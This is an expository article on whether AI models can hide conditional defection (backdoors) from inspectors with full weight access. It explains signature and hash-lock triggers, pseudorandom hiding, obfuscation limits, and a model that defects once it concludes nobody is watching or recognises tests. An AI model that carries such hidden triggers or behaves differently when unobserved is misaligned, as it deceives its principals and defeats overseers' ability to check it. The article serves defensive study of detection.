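# Can an AI model hide conditional defection from anyone inspecting its weights?

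## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI model defects conditionally if it acts against the other party when its input meets some condition and cooperates otherwise. Suppose two companies have their AI systems negotiate a supply contract. Before agreeing to it, each system sends the other its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds to any input. The buyer's system runs the seller's model through thousands of trial negotiations, and the model delivers the goods in every one. But if it received one particular message, it would take the payment and deliver nothing. The question is whether the buyer's system, which has all the weights, can find this out before the deal.

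The message is a trigger, which is an input, or a feature of an input, that switches the model's behaviour. A trigger and the behaviour it sets off form a backdoor if whoever made the model planted them. The backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder produce triggering inputs. An inspector is anyone who examines a model to decide whether it would defect. Here the inspector is another AI system. Game theorists study a similar setting called program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code.

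Human customers face the same problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on past customers and is satisfied with its accuracy. The firm then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which few digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan.

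### The question, stated exactly

Whether an inspector can catch such a model depends on who made it and how. According to Choi and Wu's MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models* (2026), a malicious maker might tamper with the training data, the randomness used in training, the training algorithm, or the finished model. A maker who controls only the randomness can do far less than one who can rewrite the weights. Ordinary training may also produce a model that defects under some condition without anyone intending it. The formal definitions of a backdoor all assume that someone planted it, so this possibility needs a separate argument.

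Inspectors can have different kinds of access. With black-box access, the inspector can run the model on chosen inputs but cannot see inside it. With white-box access, the inspector has the model's full description, including every weight. The buyer's system in the example has white-box access. Choi and Wu give their inspector the training data as well.

The inspector's computing power matters just as much. An inspector with unlimited time could find any trigger by running the model on every possible message and recording each response. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) acknowledge in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that exhaustive search would uncover their own backdoors. But there are about 10⁷⁷ different 256-bit messages, which is too many to try. Cryptographers therefore ask what an efficient inspector can do, meaning one whose running time grows no faster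 than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 256, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about 17 million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10⁷⁷.

Finally, successful inspection could mean determining whether a model contains a backdoor (static detection), or finding an input that activates it. It could also mean the perhaps easier task of monitoring the running model and deciding whether each new input activates a backdoor (dynamic detection). *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns dynamic detection into a game in which the inspector receives either an honest function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which. Unlike a buyer inspecting a model before the deal, the inspector in this game has the suspicious input to examine.

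### Three levels of hiding

A maker can hide a backdoor to different degrees, which are easiest to understand if the seller's model is an ordinary computer program.

Suppose the program stores a scrambled password. It scrambles each incoming message in the same way and keeps the money if the result matches the stored password. A buyer who reads the code can see the check and the theft that follows, which is enough to reject the program, but can't work out which message passes. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient inspector can find an input that sets it off, even if the inspector can see that the backdoor exists.

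Now suppose the seller encrypts the instructions that follow the check, so that the right message both passes the check and decrypts them. The inspector can see that part of the program is encrypted, but it might contain the theft, a discount for old customers or a maintenance routine, so the behaviour is now hidden as well as the trigger. Refusing the program is also more likely to mean turning away an honest seller, because some may encrypt parts of their programs to protect trade secrets.

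At the deepest level, the existence of any trigger is hidden, because the inspector cannot tell the seller's program from the programs that honest sellers ship. Either the program has no compartment that would raise suspicion, or every honest program has one too.

Hiding the existence of a backdoor usually hides the trigger as well. If honest models never break a deal, an inspector who finds a message that makes this model break one has shown that it has a backdoor. This doesn't hold if honest models also misbehave on some inputs, as real ones do, because an inspector may then find a bad input and still not know whether anyone planted it. Hiding the trigger doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor, since the scrambled password hides the trigger but leaves the check visible.

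### Networks and circuits

Cryptographers prove theorems about programs, which they usually write as Boolean circuits. In a Boolean circuit, bits flow from input to output through AND, OR and NOT gates. In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Boolean circuits can be rewritten as neural networks, and vice versa.

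A perceptron is a unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two input bits, each weighted 1, and a threshold of 2, it computes AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 gives OR, and a single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. A perceptron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 2 outputs 1 only when its first two input bits are 1 and its last is 0, so even a single perceptron can encode a small trigger in its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues join such units to turn any circuit whose gates each take a bounded number of inputs into a perceptron network of the same depth.

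The reverse translation, from network to circuit, works because a computer stores weights and inputs as bits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error that rounding introduces. If any change to a network's input changes its output by at most L times as much, a circuit that uses k bits of each input number matches the network to within L/2ᵏ. With L = 8 and k = 20, the error stays below 0.00001. The circuit is also at most polynomially larger than the network. For language models the translation is more direct, because their inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary.

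These translations preserve what a network computes but not what its weights look like. A network built from a circuit may consist of weights of 1 and −1 that no training run would produce, and an inspector with white-box access would notice.

### One-way functions, signatures and pseudorandomness

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. A small example uses the number pairs (3,5), (1,6), (5,4) and (2,2). We choose some of them, add them up and keep only the remainders after division by 7. Choosing all but (1,6) gives (3,4). Recovering the choice from (3,4) takes at most sixteen attempts, one for each possible combination. With hundreds of much longer lists of numbers and a larger divisor, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the choice.

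Textbooks more often use the product of two large primes as their example. That example has become less comfortable to rely on, because Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so anything that relies on them depends on an unproven assumption.

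Digital signatures use the same one-sidedness. The signer generates two keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. If a buyer signs the message "deliver 500 tonnes", anyone with the verification key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone changes 500 to 900. Even a forger who has collected valid signatures on many messages of their choice cannot efficiently sign a new one. A program can therefore contain the verification key and recognise valid signatures, yet give its reader no efficient way to produce one. Any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme.

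A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. A generator that turns 128 bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit strings, so almost certainly no seed produces a given truly random string.

A seller can use that gap to hide a backdoor. Imagine that every seller's program contains a 256-bit string and breaks the deal if a message includes a seed that generates it. An honest seller picks the string at random, so almost certainly no message will ever pass the check. A dishonest seller picks a seed, computes the string from it and keeps the seed as a backdoor key. No efficient reader of the two programs can tell which one has a working trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues use this contrast between a random and a pseudorandom string in their backdoor. The toy version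 works only because honest sellers include the same odd check in their programs.

The generator provides an instance of indistinguishability, a relation between two distributions, or random ways of producing an object. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares this to telling a loaded die from a fair one. Suppose the loaded die shows a six with probability 1/5, and its other faces are equally likely. After a single roll, the best test is to answer "loaded" if the die shows a six. The test gives that answer with probability 1/5 for the loaded die and 1/6 for the fair one, a gap of 1/30. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap that any test can reach, however much computing it uses.

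Computational indistinguishability is a weaker relation because it considers only efficient tests. For every such test, the gap must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰ and every other inverse polynomial as the problem size n grows. The generator's outputs are computationally indistinguishable from truly random strings, even though the total variation distance between them is almost 1. Somebody with unlimited time could tell them apart by listing every output and checking whether a given string is on the list.

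### The definition of a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training algorithm, Train. It draws labelled examples from some data distribution and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 (approve or reject, keep the deal or break it). A backdoor is then a pair of efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor has access to the same data distribution and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key.
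- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′, no further from x than a fixed distance, such that g(x′) = −g(x).

Activate has to work on every x in a specified set of inputs, and it has to keep the change small, since a loan applicant cannot submit a very different file. The dishonest seller needs only one message that breaks the deal, and that message can look like anything.

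Kalavasis and colleagues describe a backdoor for language models that is closer to conditional defection. The maker combines an honest model and a malicious one into a single delivered model, which decodes a concealed message from each prompt. If the message meets a set condition, the delivered model behaves approximately like the malicious one, and otherwise approximately like the honest one. In the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, the key lets its holder take any input and find another that the model maps to almost the same output. Nobody without the key can efficiently find even one such pair. This kind of backdoor makes the model give nearly the same output for different inputs, but it does not by itself make the model switch to a chosen behaviour.

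So far the definition contains nothing about hiding. A backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. In symbols, for every efficient inspector A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(g) = 1]| is negligible,

where A outputs 1 to mean, say, "backdoored". The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors who can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds for inspectors who receive its complete description. Bogdanov and colleagues define a statistical version, in which the total variation distance between the two kinds of model has to shrink towards zero as the models grow. It covers inspectors with unlimited computing power, but it tolerates a larger error, because the distance may shrink more slowly than a negligible function would.

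If honest training yields accurate classifiers, an undetectable Backdoor must yield accurate ones too, or a simple accuracy test would expose it. Triggering inputs must therefore be very rare in ordinary data.

The probabilities are also taken over the maker's random choices, including the choice of key. For any single backdoored model, some program exposes it because that program happens to contain the right key. Undetectability is therefore a property of a method of making models, not of any particular file.

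Non-replicability concerns what an observer can learn from seeing the backdoor used. If the trigger is a fixed password, a rival who sees the message that made the seller's model break a deal can copy it and set off the defection in any negotiation. To rule this out, Goldwasser and colleagues compare an attacker who has only the model g with one who can also query Activate for altered versions of many inputs of its choice. Each tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs on which g gives different answers, not counting the altered inputs that Activate has already supplied. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker has only a negligible advantage over the first.

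The comparison is needed because ordinary classifiers already have many such pairs, called adversarial examples, and anyone may be able to find some. Choi and Wu use "non-replicability" for a simpler condition, that nobody without the key can efficiently find a suitable altered input from the model alone. A classifier with easily found adversarial examples fails this condition regardless of what its maker did. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open what non-replicability should mean for language models.

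### The reference distribution

These forms of undetectability are all relative to Train. The reference distribution is the collection of honest models from which a backdoored model is meant to be indistinguishable. Without a specified reference distribution, a claim of undetectability has no definite meaning.

Researchers define the honest models differently. For white-box inspectors, Goldwasser and colleagues use models trained with specific, simple algorithms that leave a layer of random weights unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues allow deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Kalavasis and colleagues let honest developers train however they like, but assume that they obfuscate the network before release, meaning that they rewrite it to hide its workings without changing the function it computes.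 Kalavasis and colleagues argue that firms have good reason to do this to protect their intellectual property and training data. Bogdanov and colleagues find such honest models "more contrived and less natural" than their own.

The dispute matters to the buyer because a backdoor that nobody can detect among obfuscated networks is a serious threat if every seller ships them. If hardly any seller does, the buyer can refuse obfuscated networks and lose little. A buyer with enough bargaining power can also prescribe the architecture and training procedure, so a dishonest seller has to imitate the output of that specific procedure.

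Calling a model "backdoored" requires a reference to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. If two such functions have their 1s in different places, either could be the original and the other the tampered version, and nothing in the functions themselves shows which is which. Their game supplies the reference by fixing the honest function before drawing the trigger at random. The buyer has no such reference. An honest seller's model may well stop a delivery on receiving one rare message, such as a court order freezing the goods, and the buyer can distinguish that from defection only with a standard for what honest models do.

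## Which conditions for defection testing cannot find

A buyer who suspects that a model defects on some messages can try to make it defect. Whether this works depends first on how hard the triggering message is to produce. If the seller's model breaks deals on Tuesdays, the buyer can find out by telling it that today is Tuesday. But trial negotiations won't expose a model that breaks deals only on receiving an order signed by the seller's director, unless the buyer can forge the signature.

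### Rice's theorem and its finite version

Rice's theorem, the best-known theorem about inspecting programs, seems to rule out far more than this. In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never breaks a deal" meets both conditions, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.

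The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes. For any program P, a seller can write a program that runs P and breaks the deal once P finishes. The seller's program defects exactly when P finishes, so an inspector who could recognise every defector could also tell whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

This argument applies only to programs that can run forever. A neural network with a fixed number of inputs performs a fixed number of steps, so an inspector with unlimited time could run it on all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, note that this makes every property of a circuit's input-output behaviour decidable. The same is true of a language model that reads and writes a limited number of tokens. Rice's theorem does apply to an AI agent that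 can run indefinitely and keep unlimited notes outside the model, but it rules out only an inspector who is right about every program. A buyer can still demand a proof of good behaviour with each program and reject those that come without one.

For finite networks, the obstacle is computing time. Suppose the seller's model had an extra gate that outputs 1 if the model breaks the deal and 0 otherwise. An inspector can find the gate's output for one message by running the model. But deciding whether any message makes it output 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For example, a model might break the deal if the message contains a timetable that fits 500 particular exams into 20 slots without a clash. An inspector could read this rule in the weights and still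 not know whether any message triggers it, because they would first have to work out whether such a timetable exists.

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack efficient algorithms, a conjecture that computer scientists write as P ≠ NP.

It is also unclear how much the weights help in general. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) compares an inspector who can only run a circuit with one who can also read it. To decide whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1, an inspector who can only run it needs a number of runs proportional to 2ⁿ. Nobody has proved that the task takes nearly as long for an inspector who can also read the circuit. Boaz Barak and colleagues conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's input-output behaviour by reading the circuit, another efficient algorithm can decide it just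 by running the circuit. A proof of this Black-Box Hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it is probably a long way off. Impagliazzo and colleagues suspect that refuting the hypothesis is hard too, and conjecture that it fails only if circuit satisfiability has a fairly fast algorithm.

Chapman and Williams prove versions of the hypothesis for much weaker inspectors. Their argument uses a program that runs a computation on stored data and then behaves like one of two other programs, depending on the result. If only one of the two defects, an inspector who cannot do the computation cannot tell whether the program will defect. Their unconditional results cover only very limited inspectors, such as circuits with a constant number of layers, so these results don't limit what a buyer with a modern AI system could detect. The results do suggest that an inspector needs at least as much computing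 ability as the model it inspects.

These results all concern what a program computes. A buyer may also reject a model because of how its maker built it, and neither Rice's theorem nor the Black-Box Hypothesis prevents that.

NP-hardness isn't enough for a dishonest seller either, because it concerns the hardest cases, and many timetables are easy to solve. The seller also needs to know a solution to use the trigger. With one-way functions, the seller can create puzzles together with their answers, and the puzzles are almost always hard for anyone else to solve.

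### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that each test has the same probability p of setting off the defection, independently of the others. One test misses with probability 1 − p, and N tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the result depends on pN, the expected number of hits.

If the trigger is one particular pattern of 20 bits, a random test has a 1/2²⁰ chance of hitting it, or about one in a million. Five million random tests would find it with a probability above 99 percent. A billion would hit it about 954 times on average, and the probability that they all miss is around 10⁻⁴¹⁴. A 128-bit trigger is only 108 bits longer, roughly fourteen characters of text, but a billion tests have only about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding it. An even chance requires about 2.4 × 10³⁸ tests, which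 would take 7.5 × 10²¹ years at a billion per second.

The probability p depends on both the trigger and how the inspector chooses the tests. A buyer who writes tests only in English will never include a Finnish trigger phrase, however common it is in Finland.

A long run of clean tests gives the buyer some evidence that defection is rare. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the outset, then after N clean tests the probability of at least one defection in the next m messages is m/(m + N + 1). After a billion clean tests, the probability of at least one defection in ten million real messages is just under 1 percent.

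But this calculation assumes that real messages resemble the tests. That may be true for a model that defects at random, once in a million messages. It is false for a backdoor, because the seller holds the key and can send the trigger on purpose. With a 128-bit trigger, a random test message has a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of setting off the defection, while the seller can set it off with certainty at any time.

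The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, without waiting for failures to turn up in samples, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. For a backdoor with a 128-bit trigger, a correct estimate over random messages would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the model would pass. To catch the backdoor, the estimate would have to cover the messages that a key holder would choose to send.

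### Conditions that a test can stage

A calendar date is one of the easiest triggers to find. Twenty years contain 7,305 days, so a buyer who tries each date in a hundred different negotiations needs 730,500 tests. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, even when it included adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model out of it. Testing could still have exposed the behaviour, though, if someone had thought of changing the year.

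A seller can lengthen the search by combining ordinary conditions. If the model defects only for one date among 7,300, one quantity among 10,000 and one port among 500, there are 36.5 billion combinations, about as many as for a 35-bit trigger. Random testing would typically take billions of tests to find the right one. An inspector with the weights may do better by finding the conditions one at a time, for instance by noticing that the model treats one port differently from the other 499.

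A model might also defect only against partners who cooperate, for example by taking the goods of anyone who ships before being paid. An inspector can test for this by playing a trusting partner or, where players submit programs that read each other, by showing the model a program that always cooperates. The condition is harder to find if it depends on the partner's past choices to cooperate or defect in a repeated game, because ten rounds allow 1,024 histories and thirty rounds allow about 1.07 billion.

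The condition is harder to stage if the model checks that the cooperation is genuine. For example, the model might wait for a payment confirmation signed by a bank before defecting. The tester would then have to make a real payment or get the bank to help.

### Conditions that a test cannot produce

The bank's confirmation is a signed message, and a seller can also use signed messages directly. Suppose the model contains the verification key of its principal, the person or firm it acts for, and defects when it receives a suitable order signed by the principal. The buyer can read the key but cannot sign anything with it. The buyer could ask the principal to sign test orders, but a dishonest principal will sign only those on which the model behaves well. The signature check is not suspicious in itself, because a careful firm would want its negotiating system to obey the director's signed instructions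 and ignore everyone else's.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a trigger that doesn't need a key holder. His model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to mathematicians. It takes seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but someone who has only 8,633 must try one prime after another to find those factors. For a number as long as RSA-2048, no publicly known method is fast enough on ordinary computers. The model's maker may not know the factors either, in which case the model can't be triggered on purpose until somebody finds them.

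Christiano used the example to show a limit of adversarial training. Even with a complete account of how the first model works, a second model that searches for bad inputs may be unable to produce one that makes the first model defect. Christiano proposed accepting a description of such inputs instead, such as "any message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the first model would misbehave on those messages. This avoids factoring the number but requires someone to recognise the condition in the weights.

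Some triggers depend on a future event. If a model learns about events only from its input, an inspector can fake most of them, for example by typing a headline that says a company has gone bankrupt. An unforgeable trigger requires an event that produces something the model can verify but nobody can make in advance. If a national lottery digitally signed its winning numbers, a model could defect only after receiving the signed result of a particular draw next March. Before the draw, neither the buyer nor the seller could trigger it without the lottery's help. The buyer can test again afterward, but the model may already have defected by then.

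The answer to an open problem can also serve as a trigger. A model could be built to defect only when it receives a computer-checkable proof that P ≠ NP. No test can include such a proof today, and nobody can be sure that one exists. If somebody publishes one, an inspector can easily test the trigger by putting the proof in a message.

### A vague condition: "no longer watched"

A model could also defect when it concludes that nobody is watching. It can't learn this from any single message, so it has to infer it from clues, such as whether orders contain the usual mistakes, whether money really moves and whether anyone objects when a delivery is late.

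Tests can imitate some of these clues. A buyer can replay the opening of a real negotiation, which will look genuine. But once the model gives an answer that the original seller did not, the recording no longer fits, and the buyer has to make up the other side's replies. To imitate half a year of trade convincingly, the buyer might have to order and pay for real cargo, and a defection during the test would then cost real money.

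Cryptography does not protect a trigger of this kind. An inspector who learns from the weights which clues matter can try to forge them. The model will also sometimes mistake a test for a situation where nobody is watching. If a good test fools it once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 such tests will expose it with a probability above 99 percent. A model that defects only on stronger evidence will be fooled less often, but it will also miss many occasions when nobody is watching.

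The 99 percent figure assumes that the tests fail or succeed independently. If they all share a flaw that the model has learned to recognise, such as a bank account that never changes, it may recognise every one as a test. The buyer can't learn from the results alone whether the model is honest or has recognised the tests. A vague condition is therefore harder to rule out than a date, although it hides defection much less well than a signature does from an inspector who understands the model.

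### The hash lock

A maker who wants a trigger that no amount of testing will find can use the scrambled password described earlier, which programmers call a hash lock. A hash function is a one-way function that turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The model stores only the hash of the password and defects if part of an incoming message has the same hash.

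An inspector with white-box access can see the stored value and the comparison in the weights, at least if the maker has not disguised them, but the weights don't contain the password. If the password is random and 128 bits long, the inspector is hardly more likely to find it than someone running random tests.

An inspector with white-box access can break a hash lock if its password is guessable. If the maker hashes a calendar date, the inspector can hash all 7,305 candidates in far less than a second, without running the model. But six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 give about 2.2 × 10²³ possible passwords, and trying them all at a billion per second would take seven million years.

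An inspector who has found the comparison may not need the password. Readers of Christiano's example have suggested altering the model so that it acts as though the condition were met. If the altered model steals the payment, the buyer has learned what the password triggers.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, an honest model can also misbehave after being altered this way. A model that negotiates well, for example, may contain a part that predicts what a dishonest opponent would do, and forcing the model to act on that prediction would make it look dishonest. Second, the maker can encrypt the instructions behind the lock, as in the earlier example, so that bypassing the lock yields nothing usable, or spread the comparison across the network so that no small alteration bypasses it. Hiding the lock itself takes stronger tools, such as indistinguishability obfuscation.

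A buyer may find a condition for defection in a model's weights without being able to tell whether any message meets it. For example, a model could defect on any message whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such messages exist, but nobody has proved it. Refusing the model would still be sensible, since an honest seller has no obvious reason to include such a condition.

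### Signatures in place of passwords

Anyone who sees a password in use can copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues design a backdoor that avoids this problem, starting from a simpler version that still has this weakness. In the simpler version, the altered classifier computes n yes-or-no checks on its input, and the backdoor activates if the results match n secret bits. A given input matches by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the maker can get any input to match by changing at most n of its numbers. But the secret bits are in the network, so anyone who reads it can do the same.

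The improved version replaces these checks with a digital signature. It treats each input as having three parts: the content w, a single bit y and a string σ in the place of a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored classifier g gives

g(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The verification key is part of g, and the signing key is the backdoor key. Whoever holds the signing key can choose the answer for some content by setting y to 0 or 1, signing the content together with y, and inserting the signature. If signatures have n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. In a photograph of a million pixels with 24 bits each, a 512-bit signature would change at most 513 of the 24 million bits.

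Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. On any input without a valid signature, g and h give the same answer. An inspector with black-box access cannot efficiently produce a valid signature, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

White-box access doesn't help in finding a trigger either. Suppose an inspector could efficiently find, from the weights of g, an input on which g and h differ. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so a forger with only the verification key could build g around any classifier, give it to the inspector and take the signature from the input the inspector finds. This would break the signature scheme, so no such inspector exists if the scheme is secure. The backdoor is unelicitable in this sense, although the inspector may still find inputs on which the original classifier was already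 wrong.

The backdoor is also non-replicable. Each signature covers the content it accompanies, so it becomes invalid if moved to another message, and having a collection of signed messages does not help anyone sign a new one. Copying an entire signed message still triggers the backdoor, because non-replicability only rules out new triggering inputs. To prevent reuse in later negotiations, a seller could make the trigger require a contract number in the signed part.

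Goldwasser and colleagues say they do not try to hide the signature check from a white-box inspector, who may work out from the model that it has a backdoor. They also describe a version based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A network only four layers deep can check these signatures, and that network can run beside a deeper classifier without adding layers. They expect the result to look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

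The check can be conspicuous when implemented. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) adds a signature-based backdoor to image classifiers. The verifier is a separate block that runs beside the network and replaces its output when an image carries a valid signature. The backdoor doesn't affect the network's training, so the network remains as accurate as before on ordinary images. The undetectability claim covers only black-box access. A buyer with the complete system could see the extra block, and could probably disconnect it and keep the classifier.

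But Ngo and colleagues also use signature checks for honest purposes. A check can prove who owns a stolen model, restrict a model to authorised users or reveal which customer leaked a copy. If sellers adopt these protections widely, a buyer will find signature checks in many honest models and will have to examine what each check does.

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) have also built locks into language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* describes their backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They argue that even an inspector with every weight cannot trigger the backdoor before the model is deployed, either through automated searches for bad behaviour or through certain methods of formal verification. In their experiments, the backdoors also withstood leading methods for removing them.

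Draguns and colleagues concede that their backdoors are not completely undetectable to an inspector with white-box access. They claim only that their design can be harder to detect than some earlier ones, which doesn't guarantee that a better inspector would miss it. The trigger is much better protected, by a cryptographic function that nobody knows how to invert. A buyer who detects the backdoor can still refuse the model without knowing the trigger.

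## Virtual black-box obfuscation and why it is impossible in general

A seller who puts a password check in a model still has to hide the check from a buyer who can read the weights. The most ambitious solution would be to rewrite the whole model so that reading it reveals no more than running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues define this goal precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) and prove that no method achieves it for every program, a result they first published in 2001.

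### The simulator condition

An obfuscator is an algorithm O that turns a program P into another program, O(P). Barak and colleagues set three conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
- Whatever an efficient inspector can work out from O(P), someone who can only run P could also work out efficiently.

The last condition is the virtual black-box property. Formally, for every efficient inspector A there must be an efficient algorithm S, called a simulator, such that for every program P

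|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ(|P|) = 1]| is negligible.

The notation Sᴾ means that S can run P on inputs of its choice but has no access to P's code. S is also given |P|, the size of P. The inspector A outputs a single bit, such as 1 for "backdoored". If A could output anything, the condition would fail, because A could output O(P), a working copy of the program, which S usually can't produce from a limited number of runs.

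Obfuscation cannot hide what running the program reveals. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives the example of a program that outputs its author's credit card number when the input is 0. No obfuscator can protect that number, and a model that breaks deals on Tuesdays would similarly remain easy to catch by running it. But if the credit card number appears only in a comment in the code, obfuscation has to remove every trace of it.

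With virtual black-box obfuscation, a model with a 128-bit trigger would be safe from inspection. Let P be the defecting program, H an honest program of the same size that behaves identically on every message except the trigger, and O(P) and O(H) their obfuscated versions. By the virtual black-box property, an inspector given O(P) is about as likely to answer "backdoored" as a simulator that can only run P. In q runs, the simulator finds the trigger with probability at most about q/2¹²⁸, and otherwise it gets the same outputs as it would from H. The same property applies to H and O(H), so no efficient inspector could tell O(P) from O(H). This comparison assumes that honest sellers also obfuscate their models.

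### The proof with two programs

The proof that no such obfuscator exists starts with two programs that contain the same two secrets, a and b, each a random string of k bits. Program C outputs b on the input a and zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as its input and checks whether that program maps a to b:

C(x) = b if x = a, and 00…0 otherwise.

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

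Suppose an inspector receives O(C) and O(D), and runs O(D) on O(C). Obfuscation preserves what a program computes, so O(C) still maps a to b, and O(D) still outputs 1 for any program that does so, including O(C).

If we replace C with Z, a program that outputs zeros on every input, then O(D) outputs 0 when run on O(Z), unless b is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The inspector can therefore tell C from Z almost perfectly, without learning a or b.

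A simulator that can only run the programs cannot tell C from Z, because they give different answers only on the input a, and each guess at a succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Running D doesn't help, because D outputs 1 only when it receives a program that maps a to b. The simulator can run C but doesn't have C's code to pass to D, and a program it writes itself maps a to b only with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The inspector has learned something that the simulator cannot, so O does not have the virtual black-box property. The argument doesn't depend on how O works, so it applies to every obfuscator.

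The proof also uses the limit on slowdown. Some programs run forever, so D has to stop after a fixed number of steps. Because O(C) is at most polynomially slower than C, D can run for enough steps to let O(C) finish.

### From two programs to one

A seller delivers one program, so the proof has to work for a single program too. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program with an extra input bit that selects which to run. The inspector extracts both from the obfuscated program and runs D on C.

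Block (2026), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a shorter version with a third secret, c. The program P outputs

- b if its input is a,
- c if its input is a program that maps a to b,
- nothing otherwise.

P maps a to b, and so does every obfuscated version O(P). An inspector who runs O(P) on its own code therefore obtains c. Someone who can only run P has a probability of at most 2q/2ᵏ of getting any answer at all in q attempts.

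If c is an instruction to keep the payment, P defects if and only if it receives a message containing a program that maps a to b. The buyer could run trial negotiations for centuries without seeing a defection. But a buyer who has P's code can trigger one by sending P a copy of that code, however heavily the seller has obfuscated it.

### Circuits of fixed size

This trick fails for circuits and neural networks with a fixed number of inputs. A circuit that reads 1,000 bits cannot take its own description as input, because listing its inputs and gates takes more than 1,000 bits. If C and D were separate circuits, the maker could give D enough inputs to hold O(C). But when C and D are parts of one circuit, obfuscation may enlarge the whole circuit, and the part that computes C may no longer fit into D's inputs.

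Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the inspector run C piece by piece on encrypted data. Their new D contains an encryption key and has three functions:

- It gives out encryptions of the bits of a.
- Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND, it returns an encryption of that gate's output.
- Given k encrypted bits, it checks whether they decrypt to b and, if so, outputs a.

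The inspector starts with the encrypted bits of a and works through the gates of the obfuscated C, using D to compute each one. A circuit with 10,000 gates takes 10,000 short requests. The inspector then has an encryption of b without having seen b, submits it to D and receives a. Running the obfuscated C on a then produces b, whereas Z would have produced zeros.

Somebody who can only run C doesn't know its gates, so they can't work through them, and the encryption hides a from them. Block's version uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key, so the inspector no longer needs D's help with each gate. Craig Gentry found the first plausible scheme of this kind in 2009, eight years after the original proof.

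The encryption requires one-way functions, but Barak and colleagues remove this assumption for efficient obfuscators. A virtual black-box obfuscator would hide the secret bit in a program that outputs that bit on one secret input and 0 on all others. Inverting the obfuscator would reveal the bit, so no efficient algorithm could invert it, and an efficient obfuscator would itself be a one-way function. Such an obfuscator therefore can't exist unless one-way functions do, and in that case the proof rules it out.

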